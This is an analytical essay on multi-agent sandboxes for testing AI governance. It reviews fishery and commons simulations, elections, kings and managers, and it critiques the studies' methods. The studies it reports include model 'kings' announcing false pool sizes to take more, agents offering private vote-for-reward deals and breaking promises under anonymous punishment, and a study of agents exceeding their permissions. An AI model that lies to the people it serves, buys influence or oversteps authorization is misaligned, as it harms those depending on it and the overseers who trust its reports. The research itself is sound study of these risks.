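# Multi-Agent Sandboxes as a Test of AI Governance Before Deployment

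## What a multi-agent sandbox is and what it can show about authority

A multi-agent sandbox is a contained environment in which several AI agents interact while researchers record what happens. For example, ten agents might share a budget of 1,000 credits, each with its own project to fund. Any agent may propose a purchase, but only one of them, the treasurer, may approve it. After a few hundred proposals, the log will contain the treasurer's approvals. Researchers can also check it for less obvious facts, such as whether the treasurer ever refused anyone, whether the same two agents wrote most of the successful proposals, and whether any agent found a way to spend without asking.

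Companies already put manager agents in charge of worker agents, and it is cheaper to find out which agents really make the decisions in a sandbox, where the credits are worthless. The stated aim of *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), an experiment with agents of unequal power, is to find failures before such groups are widely used.

An *agent* here is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, so that it acts as well as answers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) divides an agent into the model and a *harness*, the ordinary program code that writes the model's prompts, passes its requests to other software and feeds the results back for the next step. Ten agents can therefore run on one model and differ only in their instructions and memories. Agents that share a model form a *homogeneous population*, while a *mixed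 population* combines several models.

An *institution* is the set of rules that fixes who may do what, who decides, and what happens when someone breaks the rules. The treasurer rule is a small institution. A designer can write it into every agent's prompt or build it into the payment software, which then rejects any order without the treasurer's approval. The software check blocks unauthorised purchases whatever the agents try to do, so a count of zero is no evidence of how the agents behave.

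*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within their permissions. Its sandbox leaves the forbidden action technically possible, because an agent that can delete a user's files may still lack permission to do so, and the difference is visible only if nothing stops the agent from trying. The sandbox also gives no signal when the task is complete, since agents may overstep after finishing what the user asked for. It includes a simulated user who replies only when the agent makes contact.

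*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) mixes the two methods. Its agents play government bodies such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, and each receives objectives, powers and limits in words. A separate component, the Game Master, relays messages and determines the outcome of each action. When a run has a charter of government, the researchers put it in the agents' memories but not in the Game Master's instructions, so the charter holds only as far as the agents follow it. A consent check imposes one hard limit by preventing any agent from forcing another to act.

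A *run* is one complete execution of a simulation from its starting conditions. Runs with the same set-up still differ because, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, a small variation in one agent's output can change everything the others say afterwards. One run with ten agents is therefore closer to one observation of the treasurer rule than to ten. To claim that the rule fails, a researcher needs several runs with it and several with a different rule for comparison.

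### Three meanings of one word

In software engineering, a sandbox is an isolated environment for running code that engineers do not trust. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds sandboxes and describes how they work in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The model runs outside the sandbox. When it issues a command, a program called Inspect executes the command inside the sandbox. UK AISI grades the isolation by which tools the model can use, how well the set-up keeps it from breaking out onto the host computer, and what it can reach over a network.

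Researchers who simulate societies use "sandbox" to mean an artificial town, market or government for agents to live in. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) places these simulated worlds between static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and real deployment. Regulators use the word to mean a trial of a new product under official supervision.

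The meanings can overlap. A simulated town can run inside a secure enclosure, and usually should. But a simulated town whose agents browse the live web does not contain them well. Even if nothing escapes an enclosure, that does not show that the treasurer rule held inside it. From here on, "sandbox" means a bounded environment in which agents' actions have no effect, or only a limited one, outside it, which is broad enough to cover all three meanings.

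### How far the walls let things through

Sandboxes differ in how limited their contact with the outside is. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *permeability* for how far events inside a sandbox can affect the outside, and events outside can affect the sandbox. If the ten agents spend worthless credits and have no connection to the internet, permeability is close to zero. Outward permeability rises if the treasurer can buy real computing time, and inward permeability rises if the agents can read today's news. A *pilot*, meaning a small real deployment with extra safeguards and closer human oversight, is permeable by design.

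Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe something larger than a laboratory experiment. Their "sandbox economy" is a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by permeability and by origin. An *intentional* economy is built deliberately, for instance to experiment safely. An *emergent* economy is a by-product of many people and firms adopting agents that start dealing with each other. Unless something changes, the researchers expect an emergent economy that is vast and highly permeable. At the extreme, this would be AI agents taking part in the human economy. Calling that a sandbox stretches the word a long way, and they keep the term mainly for the contrast with economies that someone has designed and walled off.

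Tomašev and colleagues base their worry about permeable agent economies on the "flash crash" of 2010, when a stock market collapsed suddenly. The usual explanation is that automated trading programs set each other off faster than people could react. A crash among AI agents in a permeable economy could spill over in the same way. Yet Tomašev and colleagues also hold that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, since agents must deal with people and ordinary businesses for their trade to be worth anything. They look for something in between, such as a special currency for agents with human oversight of its exchange into ordinary money. But the permeability of an emergent economy results from many separate choices, so reducing it is a collective action problem.

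A research sandbox is under less pressure to open to the outside world, because its purpose is to produce knowledge. But agents that handle worthless credits in a closed sandbox may behave differently when the credits have real value, so a finding may not *transfer* from the sandbox to a deployment. This is a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which it was made.

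### The right to decide and the power to decide

The treasurer has *formal authority*, a power the rules give an agent to propose, approve, allocate, punish or remove. *Effective authority* is an agent's actual influence over outcomes, whether or not the rules grant it. The distinction comes from the economics of organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they called "real" authority, and used information to explain the gap between the two.

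Their standard case is the overloaded boss. She may overrule any proposal, but she has too many activities to look into, so she signs what her subordinates bring her. In the model a superior and a subordinate both try to learn which of several projects are worth doing. The superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each pays for the effort. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it: on average it is worth something to her too, and some of the alternatives are bad enough that she would rather not choose blind. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Her expected payoff is

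*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, *α* is the fraction of that profit she can expect from his favourite, and *g*(*E*) is what it costs her to get informed. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate decides. They occur with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, although the rules give him no power to decide anything.

In the ten-agent example, if the treasurer properly investigates one proposal in five (*E* = 0.2) and the proposers have researched theirs nine times out of ten (*e* = 0.9), the formula implies that the treasurer chooses in 20 per cent of cases, the proposers choose in 72 per cent, and nobody buys anything in the remaining 8 per cent. Every purchase carries the treasurer's approval, so an auditor who read only the rule and the approvals would conclude that the treasurer was in charge.

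In the model, more checking by the superior leads the subordinate to put in less effort. His reward for finding a good project shrinks as *E* grows, because an informed superior will choose for herself. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the argument to companies that use AI for advice. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if managers still have to approve the final decision.

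The people in Aghion and Tirole's theory weigh costs against benefits. Language models may instead defer because their training has made them compliant. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) gave a manager agent the power to send work back for revision, but a worker that ignored the order would have faced no penalty. They point out that any obedience in such a team comes from the way models respond to authoritative wording. A formal power could therefore become effective without the incentives an economist would look for, and it could also fail to become effective for reasons an economist would not expect.

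### What there is to measure

A sandbox can log every message, proposal and payment, which is more than most human organisations record. The simplest way to study authority in these logs is to count how many proposals each agent makes. The next step is to count how many of those proposals pass, which is easier to judge by looking at what the other agents do afterwards as well as at the formal vote, if there is one.

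*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18 agents over 30 rounds, twelve of them in two family clans and six without kin. The agents discussed how to divide their labour among three goods and made proposals to each other, and then each chose freely. There was no vote, nobody held an office, and no rule made a proposal binding. The researchers measured an agent's "decision authority" by how often the others adopted its proposals for them. This authority was strongly associated with how much an agent proposed (a regression coefficient of about 0.8 in both versions of the experiment) and hardly at all with how much it communicated (0.05 and −0.01).

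Ji and colleagues interpret this as control of the agenda. That is plausible, but the result is an association, and agents could instead propose more once others have begun to follow them. Decision authority also depended heavily on the harness. When the researchers removed the components that made agents reason about emotion, ethics and social ties, average decision authority fell by about 70 per cent with two of the models and 39 per cent with a third.

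Another useful measure is the number of rounds an agent stays in office, or at the top of a ranking like the one above, before another displaces it. Researchers can also record which agents have the power to punish or remove others, and how often they use it. If nine agents are allowed to dismiss the treasurer and never do, they may be content or they may be unable to organise, and the log looks the same in both cases. One way to find out is to plant a treasurer that steals and see whether the agents dismiss it.

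The usual summary of how the money was distributed is the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when a single member of a large group holds everything (with ten agents, the maximum is 0.9). The Gini can be low even when one agent rules, if that agent shares the money. In some sandboxes, whether the resource lasts matters more than how it is divided. If the budget refilled each month in proportion to what the agents had left in it, it would be a *common-pool resource*, a shared stock that renews itself but collapses if the group takes too much. The first thing to record would then be whether any of it remained at the end.

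### Why one agent at a time is not enough

Most tests of AI systems examine a single model. If a model will serve as treasurer for a group of ten agents, such a test can show whether it adds correctly or approves purchases that its instructions forbid. But the treasurer's authority depends on whether the other nine agents accept its refusals, and a test that leaves them out cannot show that.

In an experiment by Agachan and colleagues, teams of five agents wrote market reports on 43 laptops. Each laptop got two reports, from teams with the same models in the same roles, but the manager could order up to two revisions in one team and only comment in the other. Reports from the teams whose manager could only comment scored slightly higher for usefulness, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale. Reports from the teams whose manager could order revisions contained 53 per cent more hedging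 words such as "may" and "could". Before any revision, those teams' first drafts were indistinguishable from the other teams' reports, so a test of the writer alone would have found no difference. The effect is modest, and the judges were the same five language models that had filled the roles, but only the manager's power varied between the teams.

Larger rule changes can have larger effects. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) modelled seven historical political institutions as ways of organising a group of agents and tested them with three commercial models on two sets of tasks. Within a single model, the gap between the best and worst institution exceeded 57 percentage points. The ranking changed with the model and the task, and no institution was always best. These scores measure task performance, not who held power, but they show that a group's performance does not depend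 on the model alone.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which groups of agents settled on common conventions and developed strong collective biases, although the agents showed no such bias individually. The paper concludes that one cannot reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual members. It is hard to see how one could predict a convention such as "always ask agent 4 first" by studying each agent separately.

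### From artificial societies to agent societies

Multi-agent sandboxes were in use well before language models. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published *Growing Artificial Societies*, whose agents followed hand-written rules and had no other knowledge of the world. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of small game worlds for testing how agents trained by trial and error behave with unfamiliar partners. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford used language models to run the 25 agents of Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent recorded its experiences, drew broader conclusions from them and used those conclusions to plan its day. After a user suggested a Valentine's Day party, agents passed on invitations and attended. In 2024 Project Sid placed up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, and its developers reported that agents worked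 as farmers, miners and guards and obeyed rules they had adopted collectively, such as taxes. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that language models learn from texts full of farmers, guards and taxes, so Project Sid's agents may have recalled these roles rather than worked them out, and the same doubt applies to any simulated town that elects a mayor.

Whether any of these groups counts as a society depends on the definition, and Lee and colleagues propose a strict one with four requirements.

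- *Individualised objectives.* Each agent pursues an interest of its own, or its user's, even against the interests of others. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that build one program together fail this, since they serve a single goal.
- *Rules and governance.* A shared system fixes what agents may do, what they can see, how it settles conflicts and what follows a violation. Agents that run into each other on the open internet, with no common protocol, fail.
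- *Autonomy.* The agents themselves do the deciding. Conventional trading algorithms fail, because they carry out strategies that their firms wrote in advance.
- *Scale and complexity.* A large population interacts over a long time. Three agents haggling over a price are too few, and chatbots that serve enormous numbers of people without ever influencing one another do not interact.

By this standard, they argue, no existing system is a full society. Smallville was small and its agents had cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a simulation with 10,000 agents, was large enough, but its agents also had cooperative goals and its designers had fixed the rules. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population in constant contact, but nobody can tell from public posts how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their owners prompt them.

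The standard is imprecise. Lee and colleagues set no number for "large", and they mark AgentSociety down because its designers fixed the rules, although their own definition requires only that the hosting system impose them. The standard is also stricter than many questions about authority require. A manager and a worker are enough to test whether an order changes the work, and ten agents with a budget are enough to catch a treasurer that signs whatever it receives. Ten agents are probably too few for studying factions or opinions that spread through a whole population.

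## A shared fishery with equals, an elected leader or a boss

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, in which five agents share a common-pool resource, such as a lake they can overfish, and nobody is in charge. Later experiments keep its basic arithmetic but give one agent a power that the others lack, so the fishery is a good setting for studying what authority changes.

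### Five equals and a lake

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and starts full. Each month, each of the five agents privately decides how many tons to catch, and the software carries out all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until none are left. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat and note what they each want to remember. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything again. A run lasts at most 12 months, but the agents see only "many months" in their instructions, with no end date.

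The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own income over the long run, without steering it towards cooperation or greed. All five agents run on the same model and have the same limited formal authority. Each decides its own catch but cannot set a quota, fine another agent or send one away.

With a stock of *h* tons, the largest total catch that does not shrink the lake is the largest *x* for which

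2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

which is half the stock. With a full lake, that allows 50 tons, or 10 for each agent. The 50 tons left behind double to 100, and the agents can repeat this every month. Suppose they take 12 tons each instead. The first harvest leaves 40 tons, which regrow to 80. The second leaves 20, which regrow to 40. In the third month the agents ask for 60 tons and empty the lake. They have caught 32 tons each on average, against the 120 each that they would have caught in a year at 10 tons a month.

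One agent can cause the same collapse alone. If four agents take 10 tons and the fifth takes 20, the total is again 60. The fifth agent catches at most 60 tons before the fish run out, so it also does worse than if it had held back. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has enough reason to hold back, as long as it expects the others to do the same. If it expects the lake to be empty next month whatever it does, it should take what it can now.

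Most models available in 2024 failed this test. Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen of them five times in each of three scenarios: the fishery, and a shared pasture and a polluted river with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o preserved the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Many smaller models emptied it in the first month. Even GPT-4o's agents harvested an average of only 66 units each, out of a possible 120.

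Part of the problem was poor foresight. When Piatti and colleagues asked models in isolation how much to harvest, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory to tell it that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival rose by four months. They call this "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped only because they no longer had to calculate it.

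Talking was the only way these equals could restrain one another. Among the four most successful models, overuse rose by about 22 per cent when the researchers removed the discussion. A little over half of the messages were negotiation, and only 1 per cent were excuses or punishment. To test how well talking worked, the researchers added a newcomer after three months and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, GPT-4o succeeded in 5 runs out of 15, down from 8. In one run the newcomer took a large first catch, then cut back after the other four reasoned with it.

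Newer models have done better on a similar commons. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* uses a simulation called SovSim, which includes a game among four equals who cannot talk to each other. GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B preserved the resource for all 12 rounds in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. However, GPT-4o and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini also succeeded in all five. SovSim rewards agents for what they leave in the pool as well as what they take, so an easier game probably explains some of the improvement.

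### An elected leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. In the main version, eight agents share the lake for up to six cycles. After each harvest the stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, so no agent knows exactly how much is safe to take. Four agents are candidates, each with a persona ranging from altruistic (maximise the group's reward, even at your own expense) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive (maximise your own reward and minimise everyone else's). The other four are voters with neutral instructions.

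At the start of each cycle, the candidates write policies for managing the lake. Voters read these in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The winner's policy then appears in every agent's instructions for the harvest. Afterwards, only the leader sees how much each agent took and how much is left, and it writes the report that opens the discussion. In half of the experiment, the prompts allow agents to lie in public statements, so a leader can misreport the catch. The leader cannot enforce a quota or punish anyone, and every agent still chooses its own catch in private.

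Across 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders had a 55.4 per cent larger total harvest than leaderless groups and survived 128.6 per cent longer (p < 0.001 for both). With eight truthful GPT-4o agents, the elected groups lasted 4.47 ± 0.18 cycles out of six and the leaderless groups 1.90 ± 0.40. None of these leaderless groups lasted all six, although GPT-4o had succeeded in about half of its runs in the original GovSim. Groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents always emptied the lake in the first cycle without a leader, but 90 per cent of those with an elected leader lasted all six.

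The results behind this average vary widely. When the prompts allowed GPT-4o agents to lie and most candidates were self-interested, groups with an elected leader survived for 1.80 ± 0.54 cycles, about as long as groups with no leader.

The leaderless and elected groups also differ in more than leadership. A leaderless group has eight neutral agents, while an elected group includes four candidates with personas. In the balanced version, two of those candidates are told to care about the group. These two harvest modestly whether or not they win, which leaves more fish in the lake. A cleaner test would run the same eight agents without an election.

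Faulkner and colleagues come closer to that with fixed leaders, where one agent holds office throughout and there are no other candidates. Under a permanent prosocial leader, nine out of ten truthful GPT-4o groups reached the end, and the groups averaged 5.80 cycles, longer than the elected groups. Under a permanent competitive leader, none reached the end, and the average was 1.10 cycles, shorter than with no leader. The benefit depended heavily on who held the office. These results still don't separate the effect of bad leadership from that of the leader's own overfishing, because the competitive leader took about 35 units per cycle from a lake that could sustain roughly 6 per agent.

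Groups with elected leaders survived 35 per cent longer than the average for groups with a fixed leader, possibly because prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, while competitive candidates often received none. If nobody knows in advance which agent would lead well, an election reduces the risk of being stuck with a bad leader. However, groups with elected leaders shared the harvest less equally than groups with a fixed prosocial leader, scoring 0.79 against 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that all agents harvest the same amount.

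Faulkner and colleagues also looked for influence outside the elected office. They counted how often agents named each other in discussion or chose each other to speak next, and found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates. They conclude that losing candidates keep a voice. That may be right, but the count measures attention rather than effective authority over the catch. Competitive candidates also gave the others a reason to mention them, because they took nearly twice the sustainable amount per cycle in the balanced groups.

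### Moving last

An elected leader in this fishery can only persuade. The bosses and kings in SovSim can take. Their powers come from an experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, in which four anonymous players shared a pool of $120 and played once for real money. Every $3 that a player removed paid that player $1, and the four players divided whatever remained equally. Each player's payoff was

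*z*/3 + (120 − *Z*)/4

where *z* is the amount the player removed and *Z* is the total that all four removed.

Removing $3 earns a player $1 and reduces that player's share of the remainder by 75 cents, a net gain of 25 cents, so players who care only about their own earnings take the maximum of $30. Each $3 removed also reduces the earnings of each of the other three players by 75 cents. If everyone takes the maximum, the pool is empty and everyone earns $10, compared with $30 if nobody takes anything.

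In the version with equals, all four choose at the same time. In the boss version, three workers choose first, and the boss sees the result before choosing under the same $30 limit. In the king version, three peasants choose first, and the king may then take everything that is left. This gives the peasants less reason to hold back, because a peasant who leaves $3 in the pool gives up $1 and gets 75 cents back only if the king leaves the money alone.

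SovSim turns this into a game of up to 12 rounds. The remaining pool doubles after each round, up to $120, and collapses if less than $12 is left. A full pool can supply $60 a round, or $15 for each agent. If three peasants take $15 each, they leave $75. A king who also takes $15 lets the pool recover completely. A boss who takes the maximum of $30 leaves $45, which regrows to $90, so the pool shrinks but the group has time to respond. A king who takes $66 leaves $9, which collapses the pool and ends the game in the first round.

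SovSim has a fourth version in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. They see only his number, which may be false. The table gives the results for six models.

| Model playing all four roles | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
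| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Runs out of five that lasted all 12 rounds in SovSim.*

The pool collapsed early in 3 of 30 runs among equals, 16 of 30 with a boss, 23 with a king and 26 with a king who could lie. After five more models were added, for a total of eleven, survival fell on average by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could lie. Each model had only five runs under each arrangement, so a difference of one or two runs means little, but the overall decline is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

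The models reached collapse in different ways. GPT-4o-mini's peasants never took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount, but its king took about 96 per cent of what they left, which ended every game in the first round. GPT-5's boss took more than an equal share in every round, but the pool survived because the workers took less. No run lasted under GPT-5's king, partly because of the peasants. They exceeded an equal share in 64 per cent of their choices, compared with 8 per cent when GPT-5's agents were equals, and in some of their written reasoning they treated restraint as futile under an unconstrained king. With o4-mini, the peasants also contributed to the collapse by overharvesting in every round.

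When GPT-4o played the king, it took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. SovSim gives agents the number of rounds remaining, which GovSim's instructions do not, so an agent can work out when restraint stops benefiting it. A run that lasts 12 rounds may therefore still end with an empty pool. Llama-3.3-70B agents playing as equals earned $920 in total in every run, exactly what four agents earn by taking $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth, which leaves nothing in the pool.

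When kings could lie about the size of the pool, those played by the six models in the table announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, so the peasants took less and left more for the king. The rules allowed these lies, so they are weaker evidence of dishonesty than forbidden lies would be. They do show that the peasants had little protection once the king, who had the power to take, also controlled what they knew.

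Neither the names of the roles nor poor arithmetic explains the collapses. The words "king" and "peasant" might lead a model to act out a story about tyrants, so *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reran the king game with neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o still survived in all five. That covers only two models, but they are the extremes. In separate tests of arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount when asked for one, and o4-mini caught every false announcement. In GovSim, models that did better on such tests kept the resource alive for longer, but under a king, the ability to find the sustainable catch did not stop the king from taking more.

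### Human kings and model kings

Cox and colleagues recruited 280 undergraduates at two American universities. In their common-pool games, 9 groups played as equals, 8 with a boss and 19 with a king. Groups with a king left significantly less in the pool than groups of equals or groups with a boss, and the peasants in those groups also left less than equals did. A boss made no significant difference (p = 0.71), although with so few groups the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

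*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares its model kings with these human ones and concludes that GPT-4o behaves most like a person. It reports that human kings took $18.16 and GPT-4o's king $17.40 in the first round, while smaller models took three to four times as much as people. This comparison appears to mix two scales. The $18.16 comes from a chart in which Cox and colleagues plot $30 minus the amount taken, so human kings took $18.16 on top of the first $30, or about $48 in total.

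The figures for peasants need a similar correction. The $13.41 is what each peasant left of a personal limit of $30. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes it as the amount left in the whole pool when the human king moved, but three peasants can take at most $90 between them, so at least $30 always remains. The models' figures for peasants also make sense only as amounts left per peasant. The next table recalculates the comparison from the published averages.

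| King and peasants | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | King's share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $16.59 | $70.23 | $48.16 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84.00 | $17.40 | 21% |
| o3 | $19.80 | $60.60 | $12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73.20 | $25.80 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39.00 | $28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $75.60 | $72.60 | 96% |

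*The human game compared with the first round of SovSim's king game.*

On these figures, GPT-4o is far more restrained than people, and human kings fall in the middle of the range. Even the corrected comparison makes the models look better, because the human game had only one round. A human king could empty the pool without losing later income, while a model king in the first round had eleven more rounds of income to protect. A one-round version of SovSim would be a fairer comparison, and GPT-4o's large final harvest suggests that its king would look less generous in it.

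In the human experiment, Cox and colleagues paired each common-pool game with one that had the same possible payoffs, but in which players started with their own money and could contribute it to a shared fund. Kings took an average of $0.63 from the shared fund, compared with $18.16 on the same scale from the common pool. Human kings were apparently more reluctant to take money that others had contributed than money that others had left in the pool. SovSim uses only the common-pool games, where human kings behaved worst, so it can't show whether model kings make the same distinction.

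### One power at a time

SovSim's strength is that it adds powers in small steps. A boss differs from an equal only in choosing last, after seeing the others' choices. A king differs from a boss only in having no limit on what he can take, and a lying king also controls what the peasants know about the pool. Any difference in results between two neighbouring versions therefore has one designed cause, an advantage the election study lacks. However, no boss with a $30 limit gets the chance to lie, so the experiment cannot show how much harm false information does when the liar can take only a little.

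To achieve this control, the simulations remove most of what a working agent would have. An agent can affect the resource only by stating a number, which the software applies exactly. Agents have no tools, so they cannot fish in secret or alter the records. SovSim's agents also cannot talk, punish or form a coalition, and a peasant who objects to the king can respond only by taking more, which hastens the collapse. Each group runs on a single model, so there is no evidence on how GPT-4o peasants would fare under a GPT-4o-mini king.

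The election study also lasts only six cycles and SovSim twelve rounds, with earlier rounds reduced to a brief summary, so a leader has little chance to build loyalty or a record that others hold against it. No one outside the group has a stake in the lake. A real fishery has buyers, inspectors and neighbours who may notice a shrinking catch, and some of them can overrule the boss. SovSim's peasants cannot appeal to anyone or remove their king, whose place is fixed in the code for all twelve rounds. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) addresses that missing power with executable self-governance in a GovSim commons.

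## Managers, elections and informal rank

The king in SovSim keeps his position for the whole game. Faulkner and colleagues added elected leaders to the fishery, but these leaders can only persuade. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent the power to punish and lets the others vote it out. Its Hierarchical Game has five agents and 20 rounds, with an election every five rounds.

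### A round of the game

The game starts from a public goods game, in which players can pay into a pool that grows and then pays out equally to everyone, including those who paid nothing. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and privately decides how many to contribute. The software multiplies the total by 1.6 and splits it five ways. An agent that contributes *c* tokens earns

(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × *C*/5

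where *C* is the total that all five contributed.

If all five agents contribute 20 tokens, the pool of 100 becomes 160 and each agent earns 32. If one agent contributes nothing while the other four give 20 each, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each agent receives 25.6. The free-rider also keeps its 20 tokens, so it earns 45.6. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so it earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if all five contribute nothing, they earn 20 each instead of 32.

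The manager sees each agent's contribution, while the workers see only the total. The manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on rewards gives the target 3. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by free-riding, so the manager can cancel the gain by spending 5 tokens to take away 15, and it has enough to do this to two agents.

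Before an election, the incumbent defends its record, all candidates give speeches, and candidates may send private offers to voters. Each agent has one vote, and the incumbent may vote for itself. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

Seyedin and colleagues ran the game in June 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, although newer models such as GPT-5 were already available. The main text reports five runs for each condition and the appendix reports two to five, but neither reports how much the runs varied. Two of the experiments include the same condition, single-model groups with no manager and no messages. In that condition, Gemini's agents contributed something in 96 per cent of their choices in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in the other, while DeepSeek's did so in 64 and 97 per cent. Small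 differences between treatments are therefore weak evidence that the treatments had an effect.

The effect of having a manager at all is also less clear than it looks, because the groups with a manager could exchange messages and the groups they were compared with could not. Grok's agents contributed in 16 per cent of their choices without a manager and in all of them with one, an increase that Seyedin and colleagues credit to the threat of punishment. Most of the improvement probably came from the messages. With messages and no manager, Grok's agents contributed in 95 per cent of their choices and Qwen's in 62 per cent, which is within Qwen's range of 56 to 76 per cent under managers. When the researchers put a manager running on one model over four workers running on another, the results show no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings.

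### A salary and a secret punishment

In the salary treatment, the manager received 5 extra tokens a round, or 25 for a full term. In a separate condition, the manager paid 3 tokens a round. All six models played both versions in single-model groups with an elected manager. The baseline was the same groups with an unpaid manager.

Normally everyone sees whom the manager punished, by how much and why. In the secrecy treatment, punishment is anonymous. A punished agent sees only that it has lost tokens, and the others see nothing. A promise counted as broken if an agent's contribution differed from its public statement by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter.

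| Model | Deals, unpaid manager | Deals, paid manager | Broken promises, open punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

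*Private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds (one agent's part in one round), and the share of promises broken, in the Hierarchical Game.*

With a salary on offer, every model except GPT-4o made private deals. Claude and Qwen already made them when the post was unpaid, so the salary started the practice in three others. Grok's rate of 1.4 per 100 agent-rounds amounts to seven messages, since five runs of five agents over 20 rounds make 500 agent-rounds. Deal-making fell when the post cost money, which supports the idea that the agents were responding to pay.

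The instructions encouraged this response. Each agent was told to maximise its own total earnings, and all were told that candidates "may send private deal messages". An agent that offers favours to win a paid post is therefore pursuing its assigned goal by a method the prompt suggested. This is weak evidence that agents want power for its own sake, but it still matters because companies also give agents goals and communication channels.

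It is also unclear how many of the deals were about the post of manager. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as a vote in exchange for a reward, and they publish four examples. In the example from Claude, the agent asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate. In those from Qwen, Gemini and GPT-4o, the agent only suggests that two agents contribute the same amount. The researchers used pattern matching and a small language model to sort the messages, and nobody has checked the categories against human judgement. Of the deals they could follow from vote to reward, both sides kept only 18 per cent, while the voter broke 39 per cent and the manager 33 per cent.

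Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises when punishment was public but broke some when it was anonymous. Claude broke 2 per cent, however, which is at most ten messages across five runs, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences of a few percentage points. Gemini broke more promises (11.3 per cent) when only the punished agent knew who had punished it than when punishment was anonymous, so its lying did not simply rise with secrecy. The appendix lists runs of this test only for Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen, so the source of the other two models' figures is unclear.

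In the anonymous version, the manager still saw every contribution and could still punish a liar, so it was also not a clean test of whether agents cheat when nobody is watching. Anonymity meant that punishments no longer set a public example and that the manager no longer had to justify them. Since only the manager can punish, a punished agent could guess who had done it.

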